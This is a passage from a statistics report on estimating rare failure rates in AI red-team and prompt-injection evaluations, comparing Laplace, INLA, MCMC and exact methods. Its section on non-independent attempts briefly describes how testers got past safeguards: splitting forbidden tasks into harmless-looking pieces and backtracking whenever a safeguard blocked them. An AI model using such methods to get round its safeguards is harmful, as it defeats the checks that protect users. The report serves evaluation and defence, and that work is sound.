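| 0.1% | 280 to 730 | 2,800 to 7,300 |
| 0.01% | 2,800 to 7,300 | 28,000 to 73,000 |

On this scale, the computer-use test and the Gray Swan benchmark are sparser than either half of the simulation. The browser test is about as sparse as the sparser half, and the malicious coding requests are slightly denser than the denser half. The coding test is within the range of three to seven with extra safeguards and well above it without them. At the failure rate in the computer-use test, each scenario would need roughly 4,000 to 10,000 attempts, instead of 200, to reach that range.

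The range of three to seven expected failures is calculated from one simulation design and is not a proven threshold. It also applies only when groups differ moderately. The groups' levels had a variance of 1 in the main simulation and 0.5 or 3 in the tests behind the ten-trial remark, so σ was between about 0.7 and 1.7.

### Why a large number of trials gives no protection

If failures are rare enough, even a test with thousands of trials behaves like a single small count, a result known as the *Poisson limit* of the binomial distribution. Ten trials at a failure rate of 1.43%, 200 at 0.0714% and 20,000 at 0.000714% all have 0.143 expected failures. The chance of seeing no failures is 86.6% in the first case and 86.7% in the other two, and the chances of one or two failures are also nearly the same.

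The likelihood shows why this matters for a Laplace approximation. When the failure rate is small, the log-odds η are almost equal to log p, and the log-likelihood of y failures in n trials is close to

yη − n·e^η

Because n·e^η equals e^(η + log n), changing the number of trials, n, shifts the curve without changing its shape, which depends only on the number of failures, y. Running 100 times as many trials and seeing the same number of failures shifts the curve towards lower log-odds by log 100, or about 4.6.

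The error in the area under this curve can even be worked out exactly if σ is so large that the normal distribution across groups has no effect. For one or more failures, the true area is

(y−1)! / n^y

and the Laplace approximation to it is

√(2π/y) · (y/e)^y / n^y

The factor n^y cancels when we divide the Laplace area by the true area, leaving the ratio of Stirling's approximation to the exact factorial. The Laplace area is about 8% too low with one failure, 4% with two and just under 1% with ten, whether the evaluator ran a thousand trials or a million. With no failures, the true area is infinite unless we include the normal distribution across groups.

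This is consistent with the general result that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Rue and colleagues state that result for an integral of exp(n·f(x)), where f stays the same as n grows. Adding trials at a fixed failure rate meets this condition because the number of failures grows in proportion. If the failure rate falls as fast as the number of trials rises, f changes too, and the guarantee no longer applies. An evaluator who runs ten times as many trials on a system that fails a tenth as often does not get a more accurate approximation, although the upper limit on the failure rate will be much lower.

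### How much do scenarios differ?

The translation into expected failures assumed a σ near 1. Anthropic's results suggest that scenarios differ much more than that.

In the browser test, all 29 failures came from 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every scenario had the same failure rate, about 26 should have had at least one failure. A hierarchical binomial model with an average rate of 2.64% would produce about 17 such scenarios if σ were 2, 12 if it were 3, and 10 if it were 4. The best match is a σ of about 4, with a failure rate of 0.02% in a typical scenario. This is a rough estimate from two summary figures, and ten scenarios are too few to rule out a σ of 3 or perhaps 2, but a σ of 1 looks very unlikely. The estimated σ was also about 4 in the toenail data, where INLA did badly.

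The computer-use results support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 failed five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five failures came from the same scenario. If the 14 scenarios were equally risky and the attempts independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 38,000.

A σ of 4 makes the approximation much worse for individual scenarios. If the typical failure rate is 0.02%, the normal curve gives an upper 95% limit of about 31% for the failure rate of one of the 100 browser scenarios with no failures in ten attempts, while the exact limit is about 4%.

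Skewness at the peak, the usual warning sign, is only about −0.12 here, smaller than for the card-disclosure scenario, where the approximation worked well. At a failure rate of 0.02%, ten trials carry almost no information, so near its peak the curve looks just like the normal distribution across groups. But that distribution is so wide that its upper tail includes rates of 30%, and the approximation completely misses that ten clean trials make such rates very unlikely. Low skewness is therefore reassuring only if σ is small enough that the tails don't reach rates the data could rule out.

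With so many clean groups, σ may come out too high, whereas it came out too low in the simulations, so a team with mostly zero counts shouldn't assume it knows the direction of its error. For a scenario with no failures in ten attempts, the Laplace area is about 8% too high at σ = 4 and 4% too high at σ = 2, with β chosen to keep the average rate at 2.64%. Over 100 clean scenarios, this inflates the likelihood of σ = 4 relative to σ = 2 by a factor of roughly 40. The ten scenarios with failures would offset only a small part of this. A plain Laplace fit to these data would therefore probably overestimate σ and borrow too little information across scenarios.

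### Groups that mix two systems

Some of the apparent difference between scenarios may come from how Anthropic ran the tests. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that detect requests related to cyberattacks or biology and pass them to an older model to answer. Anthropic left these classifiers on during the prompt injection tests because users would encounter them too.

In the browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and failed in about 17% of those, accounting for 20 of the 29 failures. Fable 5.1 handled about 84% of attempts without a handover and failed in eight of them, or 0.9%. A scenario that triggers the classifier is therefore partly a test of a different system.

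The effect was stronger in the coding test. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test with the same kind of attacker, 7.03% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% succeeded with them. These rates are close to the 9.26% and 2.05% that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1. The densest rows in the table of tests above therefore mostly measure the older model, Opus 4.8.

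Treating the two systems as separate groups would make the model more realistic but leave Fable 5.1's own groups even sparser.

### Attempts that are not independent

The binomial distribution assumes that every attempt in a group has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. These assumptions are reasonable for ten responses to a fixed prompt, but doubtful when an attacker learns from earlier attempts.

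Anthropic says the attackers in its coding and computer-use tests refine their attacks based on how models respond. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged. If an attacker instead keeps adapting during a test, it can repeat whatever worked, and successes will cluster in the scenarios where it found a working attack. A hierarchical model would then estimate a large σ, even if the scenarios were equally risky at the start.

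Sometimes the number of trials is unclear. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever a safeguard blocks it. A check at the end determines whether the attacker achieved its goal, so it makes sense to count each run as one trial, and Anthropic made eight runs per model. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers split forbidden tasks into harmless-looking pieces, and in four sessions they obtained a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. Counting this as 4 failures in 6,500 trials would be misleading because most requests were steps in a longer attack.

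### Scenarios chosen to be difficult

The model assumes that groups come from a common population. Researchers can simulate medical data that way, but red-teamers choose scenarios they expect to cause failures.

Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks submitted in competitions, removing duplicates and keeping 1,804 that worked well across several target models. Anthropic's browser attacks came from tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic selected environments in which the model was certain to encounter the attack. In both cases, β and σ describe attacks that had already succeeded against another model. Such attacks are probably more dangerous than a random attack but may be less dangerous than one designed for the new model. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark for this reason, and it reports results only for models that were not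 targeted.

Selection makes the normal distribution across groups a less plausible assumption, though it doesn't make the integrals harder to calculate. That assumption determines much of the estimate for a group with few failures. If most attacks in a set of scenarios no longer worked and a few still did, the failure rates would form two clusters, with few in between. A normal distribution can approximate this only by being very wide, which may be another reason for the large σ in the browser test.

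### The same scenarios for several models

Red-team data are often *crossed*, meaning that evaluators run the same scenarios on several models. Anthropic's computer-use test used the same 14 scenarios for four Claude models. The 56 scenario-model combinations are not 56 separate groups, because a scenario that causes one model to fail may well cause another to fail.

Ferkingstad and Rue argue that links between groups have little effect on the accuracy of INLA. These links belong to the part of the model that is already normal, which INLA handles exactly, so the difficulty comes from the counts. They supported this with a simulation in which each group resembled the one before it, and the results were much like those for independent groups.

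Crossing scenarios with systems can reduce the sparsity. Fable 5.1 failed only twice in the 14 computer-use scenarios, but the earlier Fable 5 failed about 70 times, across six of them. A model with one u term for each scenario and another for each system could use those 70 failures to estimate which scenarios are dangerous. This would work less well if a new defence had changed which scenarios were dangerous, and two failures are too few to tell whether that happened.

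Most red-team tests also have far fewer groups than the 100 in Ferkingstad and Rue's simulations. With 14 scenarios, small errors in the integrals add up less, but the data provide much less information about σ.

### Repeats and new prompts

The election test used 300 prompts with one response each. This design provides no information about how much risk differs between prompts, because a mixture of safe and dangerous prompts produces the same pattern of single failures as 300 prompts with equal risk. The posterior for σ between prompts would therefore match the prior. Ferkingstad and Rue's simplest example has the same design, with 100 groups of one trial each, and INLA's posterior for σ still differed from MCMC's. The approximation can therefore introduce error into an estimate even when the data provide no information about it.

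Repeating a prompt helps estimate σ but adds no direct information about other prompts. Under the rough fit to the browser test, with σ = 4, the standard error of the average failure rate across scenarios of this kind is about 1.1 percentage points. Running each of the 110 scenarios 1,000 times instead of ten would take 110,000 attempts and lower the standard error only to about 1.0. Doubling the number of scenarios to 220, with ten attempts each, would take 2,200 attempts and lower it to about 0.8.

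## Which calculations do AI evaluation teams use?

Red-team data are often in the range where the Laplace approximation is inaccurate, but this affects a team's estimates only if its software uses the approximation. Most methods that researchers recommend for small AI evaluations don't use it. They either estimate each failure rate separately, which involves no difficult integral, or use MCMC. Teams that do use the approximation mainly do so through R packages such as lme4. Several AI evaluation papers from 2025 and 2026 use these packages, but none clearly applies one to very rare failures.

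| Calculation | Fits a normal curve at a peak? | Borrows strength between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook confidence interval | Yes, for the rate itself | No |
| Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval | No | No |
| Separate Beta posterior for each prompt | No | No |
| Hierarchical model fitted by MCMC | No | Yes |
| Mixed model in lme4 or glmmTMB, default settings | Yes, for each group's log-odds | Yes |
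| INLA | Yes, with corrections | Yes |

Many teams report no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

### The textbook interval

The textbook interval is itself a Laplace approximation. For y failures in n trials of a single group with failure rate p, the log-likelihood is

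ℓ(p) = y·log p + (n−y)·log(1−p)

The log-likelihood peaks at the observed rate, p̂ = y/n, where its curvature is n/(p̂(1−p̂)). A normal curve with the same peak and curvature on the log scale has variance p̂(1−p̂)/n, and its standard deviation is the textbook standard error. A Laplace approximation for one group with a flat prior on the rate therefore gives the interval p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors. Textbooks usually justify this interval by the central limit theorem instead, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normal.

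In the multi-factor login scenario, with one failure in 180 attempts, the textbook interval runs from −0.5% to 1.6%. The exact posterior under a flat prior runs from 0.13% to 3.0%, so the textbook upper limit is about half as high as it should be. For a group with few failures, a hierarchical Laplace approximation tends to set the upper limit too high instead. The errors differ because the textbook interval uses the rate scale, where the likelihood has a long tail towards high values, while the hierarchical approximation uses the log-odds scale, where the long tail is towards low values. A symmetric curve cuts off the long tail in both cases.

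With no failures, the log-likelihood peaks at p = 0, where it slopes steeply downwards. The derivation requires zero slope at the peak, so it does not apply, and the formula gives an interval of zero width. On the log-odds scale, the same approximation gives an infinitely wide interval.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations at each rate for each of four sample sizes, and repeated everything five times. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Beta posterior intervals came close to 95% even in small samples.

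A coverage of 92.5% sounds like a small problem, but it is an average over all rates, and only about 1% of the simulated rates were below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested some fixed rates, the most extreme of which was 95% success, equivalent to 5% failures. For rarer failures, the coverage follows directly from the binomial distribution. These are the figures for nominal 95% intervals from 100 trials:

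| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook interval | 93% | 63% | 10% |
| Wilson | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 96% | 98% | over 99% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, about 90% of samples contain no failures, and the textbook interval misses the true rate in all of them. The Wilson and Beta intervals miss when there is a failure, because even one in 100 trials puts their lower limit above 0.1%. This error is more benign because it overstates the risk. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. In the last two columns, the upper limits of all three alternatives are never below the true rate, so a team that only needs an upper limit could use any of them.

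Evaluators sometimes widen the textbook interval with *clustered* standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group, such as several questions about one passage. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals don't have the right coverage in small samples. When there are no failures, the clustered standard error is also zero, so it doesn't widen the interval.

Only a hierarchical model with a Beta distribution across groups worked at every sample size for clustered questions. To fit it, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of values for the common rate and the similarity of the groups, then weighted each pair by the exact probability of the counts under those values. The calculation uses no Laplace approximation, and the slowest of their Bayesian fits took 200 milliseconds.

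### Hierarchical models fitted by MCMC

HiBayES, a framework Luettgau and colleagues developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest published match to this report's model. It fits hierarchical binomial models by MCMC in the Python library NumPyro, so it avoids the Laplace error. Its levels can include repeated attempts, prompts, subdomains, domains and AI systems. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they say partial pooling keeps the estimates stable.

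A stable estimate can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the sampler misses part of the posterior. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that users must run a series of checks that the sampler has converged. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes HiBayES for relying on non-informative priors. That criticism matters most for rare failures, because a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible puts 99% of its weight above a failure rate of 1%.

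The AI Security Institute also uses the approach to study automated graders, which can favour longer outputs or outputs from related models. According to a blog post by the institute, a Bayesian model can estimate the tested system's performance and the grader's reliability at the same time.

Evaluators outside government also use MCMC. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a red-team study of attacks in different languages and formats, fitted its model of attack success with brms, an R package that runs Stan. The model has separate u terms for 363 prompts and 18 human raters, and the sampler ran four chains of 2,000 steps, discarding the first half of each. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a larger Bayesian mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models on 1,117 tasks. It calculates its reliability measures separately for every posterior draw, so the final figures reflect the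 uncertainty about the σs.

### Exact answers for separate groups

If a team gives each prompt its own Beta prior, the posterior is also a Beta distribution, so no approximation is necessary. Longjohn and colleagues used this method to test OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts. When the model always chose its most probable next word, it refused 98 of them. When its responses were sampled randomly and repeatedly, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was 94, and at least one prompt almost never led to a refusal.

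The calculation is exact, but it treats prompts as unrelated, so results on one prompt don't inform the estimate for another. Suppose a system refuses all 100 prompts ten times each. Under the prior that Longjohn and colleagues use, each prompt has only a 69% probability of a refusal rate above 95%. The expected number of prompts above that threshold is therefore only 69, despite 1,000 refusals in a row. With 50 refusals per prompt, it rises to about 98. A hierarchical model, which Longjohn and colleagues suggest as future work, could support a similar conclusion with fewer trials.

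Calculating an average failure rate takes more work. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a method for ranking models on repeated attempts at the same questions. They use a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes, such as correct, partly correct and refused. They calculate the posterior mean and variance of the average score with exact formulas, then use a normal curve only to describe the average over many questions.

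With two outcomes, using the default prior is the same as applying Laplace's rule of succession to every question. The posterior mean always ranks models in the same order as their average scores. Hariri and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, where neither outcome is rare.

For rare failures, the same prior would overwhelm the data. Anthropic's election test had one failure in 300 prompts, with one response each. The prior would add one imaginary failure per prompt and produce an estimate of 33.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 31% to 36%. For the browser test, the estimate would be 10.5%, compared with an observed rate of 2.64%. Hariri and colleagues don't propose the method for this purpose. These errors are far larger than the Laplace errors in average effects, even though the calculation is exact.

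Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the Beta distribution but let related groups share information. Subdomains such as coding in Python and coding in C++ have a common mean rate and a common measure of similarity, both of which the data help estimate. The analyst specifies a range of priors for these two quantities and reports the resulting range of posteriors. When the table has few failures, this range shows how much of the answer comes from the prior. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends the Beta model by using a mixture of several Beta distributions for systems with few attempts per prompt.

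### Ready-made intervals

Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, chooses a method automatically from the type and amount of data. Arawjo based the choices on simulations with samples of 15 to 100 items. For a single failure rate, the package uses the Wilson interval. For the difference between two systems tested on the same prompts, it uses the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the textbook formula. In Arawjo's tests, this interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for the same comparison, and ran much faster.

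Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo is critical of the bootstrap, and strongly advises against it for samples under 100. In comparisons of paired yes-or-no results, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The problem is clearest for a group with no failures, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* gives bootstrap intervals for its attack success rates. These are probably adequate for large sets of attacks with many successes, but would be useless for a set with none.

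The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give no results for individual scenarios in the browser test, which had only ten attempts each. An analyst could instead pool all 1,100 attempts into one Wilson interval, which runs from 1.8% to 3.8%, but that treats the attempts as independent. The implied standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, less than half the 1.1 points estimated earlier for the average over scenarios of this kind. The package has a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves its validation to future work.

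Most of Arawjo's paper is about AI judges, whose mistakes can matter more than the choice of interval. If a judge wrongly marks one in 200 safe responses as harmful, a system that never fails will appear to fail 0.5% of the time. Arawjo recommends correcting for this with a random sample of human labels, and evalstats requires at least 15. But at a true failure rate of 1%, 15 random labels would include a real failure only 14% of the time, so they would provide almost no information about how many failures the judge misses.

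### Mixed models that use the Laplace approximation

The Laplace error can enter published AI evaluations through mixed models fitted by maximum likelihood. Four papers from 2026 name software that uses the approximation by default:

- *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) uses lme4 to compare *scaffolds*, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent.
- *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses lme4 to study whether models abandon correct medical answers under pressure from a user.
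- *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses lme4 to analyse the accuracy of AI judges who read machine-written explanations.
- *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses glmmTMB, another R package built on the Laplace approximation, to compare models' yes-or-no answers about 200 papers.

The scaffold study and the study of AI judges each have only one set of u terms, so their analysts could switch lme4 to quadrature. The medical study has one set for questions and another for models, so lme4 can't use quadrature there.

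None of these four papers estimates the rate of a rare harmful output. The scaffold study has 5,940 attempts at 132 tasks, or 45 per task. Its reported log-likelihood implies an overall success rate between about 18% and 82%, because the results would have been easier to predict if success were rarer or more common. The information per task at the average success rate is therefore at least 6.5, which is near the top of the range of three to seven where Ferkingstad and Rue judged that INLA needed no correction. The medical study has a bigger problem than sparse counts, because it estimates the variance between models from only five of them, and maximum likelihood tends to underestimate a variance with so few groups.

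Several safety studies fit the same type of model. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) analyses chatbot responses to simulated users with delusions and includes u terms for the user and the conversation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) analyses a safety benchmark and a social bias benchmark, with a u term for each prompt. It also reports *Wald* intervals for its odds ratios. Like the textbook interval, these come from a normal curve fitted at the peak of the likelihood. A team that fits such a model with default settings therefore makes two quadratic approximations, one for the groups and one for the coefficients.

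### Are the groups in red-team studies sparse?

The clearest case is *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). Van Doren and Ford sent 726 prompts to four models and had 17 annotators rate the 2,904 responses for harm. Attack success rates ranged from about 11% to 62%. Their mixed model includes random effects (u terms) for prompts and annotators.

Whether their groups are sparse depends on what counts as a trial. Each prompt has four responses with about 16 ratings each, or about 65 ratings in total. If every rating is a separate trial, the information per prompt is about 12 at the average success rates, and the Laplace approximation should work well. But ratings of the same response are far from independent, and Van Doren and Ford report strong agreement between annotators. If each response counts once, a prompt has four trials and an information of about 0.7,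 the same as in the denser half of the simulation where INLA underestimated σ² by 25%. Treating ratings as separate trials therefore makes the approximation more accurate, but the model being approximated overstates how much evidence there is.

Attack success can also vary widely between prompts. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tracked attacks across eight model releases, estimated a prompt variance of 2.32, or a σ of 1.52. About 95% of prompts would then have odds of success between one-twentieth and twenty times the typical prompt's. That variance is well above the 1 in Ferkingstad and Rue's main simulation, so a Laplace approximation would need more information per prompt to be accurate. The approximation is probably safer for the framing study, because most of its groups are large.

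Even where the approximation underestimates σ, the error may have little effect on these papers' conclusions. Those conclusions are mostly about whether one model, format or instruction leads to more failures than another, and Laplace methods usually estimate such average effects well.

### Leaving out the clean groups

Some analyses avoid the difficult calculation by leaving out the groups that would require it. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using models, fitted a logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so their best-fitting coefficients would be minus infinity. The analysis excluded all three and used 174,928 observations from the other 27 models.

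The remaining models averaged about 6,500 trials each. If the three models without failures had similar numbers, the regression discarded nearly 20,000 failure-free trials. It found that a neutral prompt multiplied the odds of harm by 11.5 compared with a prompt that stressed ethics, but this estimate describes only models that failed at least once. A hierarchical model could have kept the other three by giving them u terms instead of separate coefficients. However, it would have had to calculate an integral for a group with no failures, which is where a Laplace approximation is weakest.

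*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI helps beginners with biology tasks, excluded small groups in advance, keeping only questions with at least ten responses from at least five people, in benchmarks with at least eight such questions. This precaution is reasonable when both outcomes are common, but a minimum of ten responses would not have excluded any of the 100 browser scenarios without a failure.

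### Practice inside companies

There are few published examples of Laplace-based models in AI evaluation, and none of the papers named here uses INLA or the mixed models in Python's statsmodels library. This is weak evidence of internal practice, because a developer can analyse its red-team results with lme4 and publish only the failure rates.

Mixed models may become more common in AI evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes them for analysing AI benchmarks. In announcing it, NIST warned that common ways of reporting benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. Teams that follow the proposal will use a Laplace approximation if they fit the model with lme4's default settings, but not if they fit it in Stan by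 MCMC.

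## How much uncertainty would remain with exact calculation?

With few failures, most of the uncertainty would remain even if every integral were exact. Suppose an evaluator tests ten attack categories with 100 trials each and sees two failures, both in the same category. Two failures is well short of the ten events per arm that Ju and colleagues advise. Pooling the categories gives a failure rate of 0.2%, while estimating them separately gives 2% for one category and 0% for the other nine.

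The ten categories may all have the same failure rate. If they did, the second failure would fall in the same category as the first about 10% of the time.

### What 100 clean trials rule out

A system with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1−p)^n. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1−p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

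Taking logarithms of (1−p)^n = 0.05 gives n·log(1−p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, log(1−p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which gives 3% for 100 trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

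Each clean category could therefore have a failure rate almost 15 times the pooled rate. For the category with two failures, the same method gives an upper bound of 6.2%. Each bound applies to only one category, so an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that all nine clean categories are below some limit has to raise that limit to about 5%.

A Bayesian upper limit depends on the prior, even for a single category. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that supposedly noninformative priors give different results when there are no events. For 0 failures in 100, a flat prior gives a 95% upper limit of 2.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives 1.9%. Priors that put even more weight near 0 and 1 can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

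Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for medical scans without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might be 95% sure beforehand that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper limit is 0.11%. An evaluator could use an earlier model's failure rate in the same way, but most of the apparent precision would come from assuming that the new model is similar.

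### How much should the categories share?

Partial pooling uses the other categories in place of outside knowledge. In the Beta version of the hierarchical model, with a common rate of 0.002 and a weight of M, the estimate for a category with y failures in 100 trials is

(y + 0.002M) / (100 + M)

The other categories in effect contribute M imaginary trials with a failure rate of 0.2%. A large M means the categories have similar failure rates. The last column of the table shows how probable the observed counts are under each M, relative to M = 50, which is close to the best-fitting value.

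| M | Estimate, failing category | Estimate, each clean category | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.02% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0.07% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.17% | 0.55 |
| No limit (identical rates) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.33 |

Two failures give little information about M. Raising M from 50 to 500 cuts the failing category's estimated failure rate by almost two-thirds, but the data are still more than half as probable as they were at M = 50. By the usual large-sample criterion for a 95% interval, the counts rule out only values of M below about 1.4, so the data are compatible with any estimate for the failing category from 0.2% to almost 2%.

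Even after choosing M, the failing category's true rate remains uncertain. Its 95% credible interval runs from 0.18% to 3.8% at M = 50 and from 0.10% to 1.2% at M = 500. Both intervals are calculated as if the common rate were known to be 0.2%. Even if all ten categories had the same failure rate, an exact 95% interval for that rate would run from 0.02% to 0.72%.

### The computational error on the same scale

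In the published test with seven observations per group, INLA's estimate of the between-group variance was a quarter below the MCMC estimate. The variance of the Beta distribution is proportional to 1/(M+1), so understating it by a quarter would move M from 50 to about 67. The failing category's estimate would fall from 1.4% to about 1.3%, and its 95% interval would change from 0.18%–3.8% to 0.17%–3.4%. The counts are 98% as probable at M = 67 as at M = 50, so an evaluator could hardly use the data to tell the two values apart.

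This example illustrates the scale of the error and is not a general bound. The INLA error was in the variance of the log-odds, not of the rates. Taking a quarter off the log-odds variance instead would move M only to about 58 and leave the estimate at about 1.3%. Other Laplace errors can be much larger. For a clean browser scenario with σ = 4, the plain normal curve gave an upper limit of 31%, while the exact limit was 4%. An error of that size is worth fixing even when the sample is small.

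Exact integrals don't guarantee good estimates. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2018), in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models*, simulated 880 settings with 3 to 30 medical studies each. Overall, models with the correct binomial likelihood estimated the average effect and its uncertainty no better than the standard method, which treats each study's log odds ratio as normally distributed. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya had expected the binomial models to do better, and found it difficult to recommend them. The simulated events were common, with baseline rates of 10% to 40%, so rare failures would provide even less information.

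### Priors on σ

In the log-odds model, σ does the job that M does in the Beta model. Since two failures say little about how much categories differ, the prior on σ has a large influence on the result. There are three common families:

- A *gamma* prior applies to the precision, 1/σ². It became popular partly because it simplifies some MCMC calculations.
- A *half-normal* prior, the positive half of a normal distribution, makes small values of σ the most plausible and very large ones extremely unlikely.
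- A *penalised complexity* prior, from Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, treats identical groups as the simplest model and penalises departures from it at a constant rate. For σ, this gives an exponential distribution. The analyst chooses a value U that σ should exceed only with probability α, which sets the rate at −ln(α)/U.

Gamma priors are easy to get wrong. The example manuals for WinBUGS, an early MCMC program, used a gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.001, intended to be uninformative. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, advises against this family because, when σ may be close to zero, the results depend heavily on the small number chosen. Simpson and colleagues prove more broadly that any continuous prior on the precision with a finite mean gives zero density to σ = 0. Such a prior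 pulls the model away from identical groups even when the groups are identical.

Fong and colleagues instead choose the gamma parameters from a plausible range of odds. If 95% of groups should have odds between one-tenth and ten times the typical group's, and the distribution of groups has very heavy tails, the parameters are 0.5 and 0.0164.

The table applies four priors to the ten-category example. The last column gives the peak of the failing category's curve if σ equals the prior's median and the typical failure rate is 0.2%.

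| Prior | Median σ | 95% of prior is below | Failing category at median σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (0.5, 0.0164) on 1/σ² | 0.27 | 2.9 | 0.23% |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.24% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.41% |
| Penalised complexity, 5% above σ = 4 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 0.64% |

If σ were 2, the peak would be at 1.5%. All four priors therefore favour much stronger borrowing than σ = 2 would justify. The half-normal prior with scale 0.5, taken from clinical trials, effectively rules out a σ of 4, the value that best matched Anthropic's browser test.

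A few events can leave such a prior almost unchanged, as medical data show. *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events* analyses three studies of a rare disease after liver transplants in children, with three cases among 210 patients. The half-normal prior for σ had a median of 0.337, and the posterior estimate was 0.33. Maximum likelihood gave exactly zero. The same paper fitted 37,773 medical meta-analyses by maximum likelihood in lme4 and got a σ of zero in 37% of them. An analyst who uses maximum likelihood to avoid priors may therefore end up assuming that all groups are identical.

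More informative data don't always solve the problem. Gelman compared priors on data from eight schools that tested coaching programmes for a college entrance exam. With one gamma prior on the precision, the posterior for σ closely matched the prior. A uniform prior on σ worked well with all eight schools, but with only three it allowed implausibly large values. Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior for five or more groups and a *half-Cauchy* prior, which has a long but declining tail, for fewer.

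A uniform prior on σ with no upper limit does not give a proper posterior here, even with ten categories. A category with no failures is compatible with any large σ, because its true log-odds could be arbitrarily low. Only a category with both failures and non-failures makes a very large σ less plausible, and the example has just one. As σ grows, the likelihood therefore falls only in proportion to 1/σ, which is too slow for its integral over σ to be finite.

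Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, suggest checking a result by changing the scale of the prior. They think overestimating σ is often less harmful than underestimating it, because it leads to less borrowing. For the failing category, less borrowing means an estimate closer to its own 2%. They also warn that credible intervals have the stated coverage only on average over the prior. If the true σ is at the high end of the prior's range, as it may be in red-teaming, the intervals can contain the true value less often than stated.

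*Sensitivity analysis in Bayesian generalized linear mixed models for binary data* (Roos and Held, 2011) provides a more formal check, which measures how far the whole posterior moves when the prior changes. More simply, a red-team report could list the failing category's estimate under two or three priors.

### When one category differs in kind

Partial pooling assumes that the categories are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one category than in another. The rates can differ, but the model treats them as random draws from one distribution.

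Suppose nine categories contain direct harmful requests and the tenth contains instructions hidden in web pages. If the system was trained to refuse direct requests but has no defence against hidden instructions, clean results in the first nine categories are poor evidence about the tenth. If the tenth category's true failure rate is 2%, pooling with M = 500 gives an estimate of 0.5% after two failures in 100 trials. After 20 failures in 1,000 trials, the estimate would still be 1.4%.

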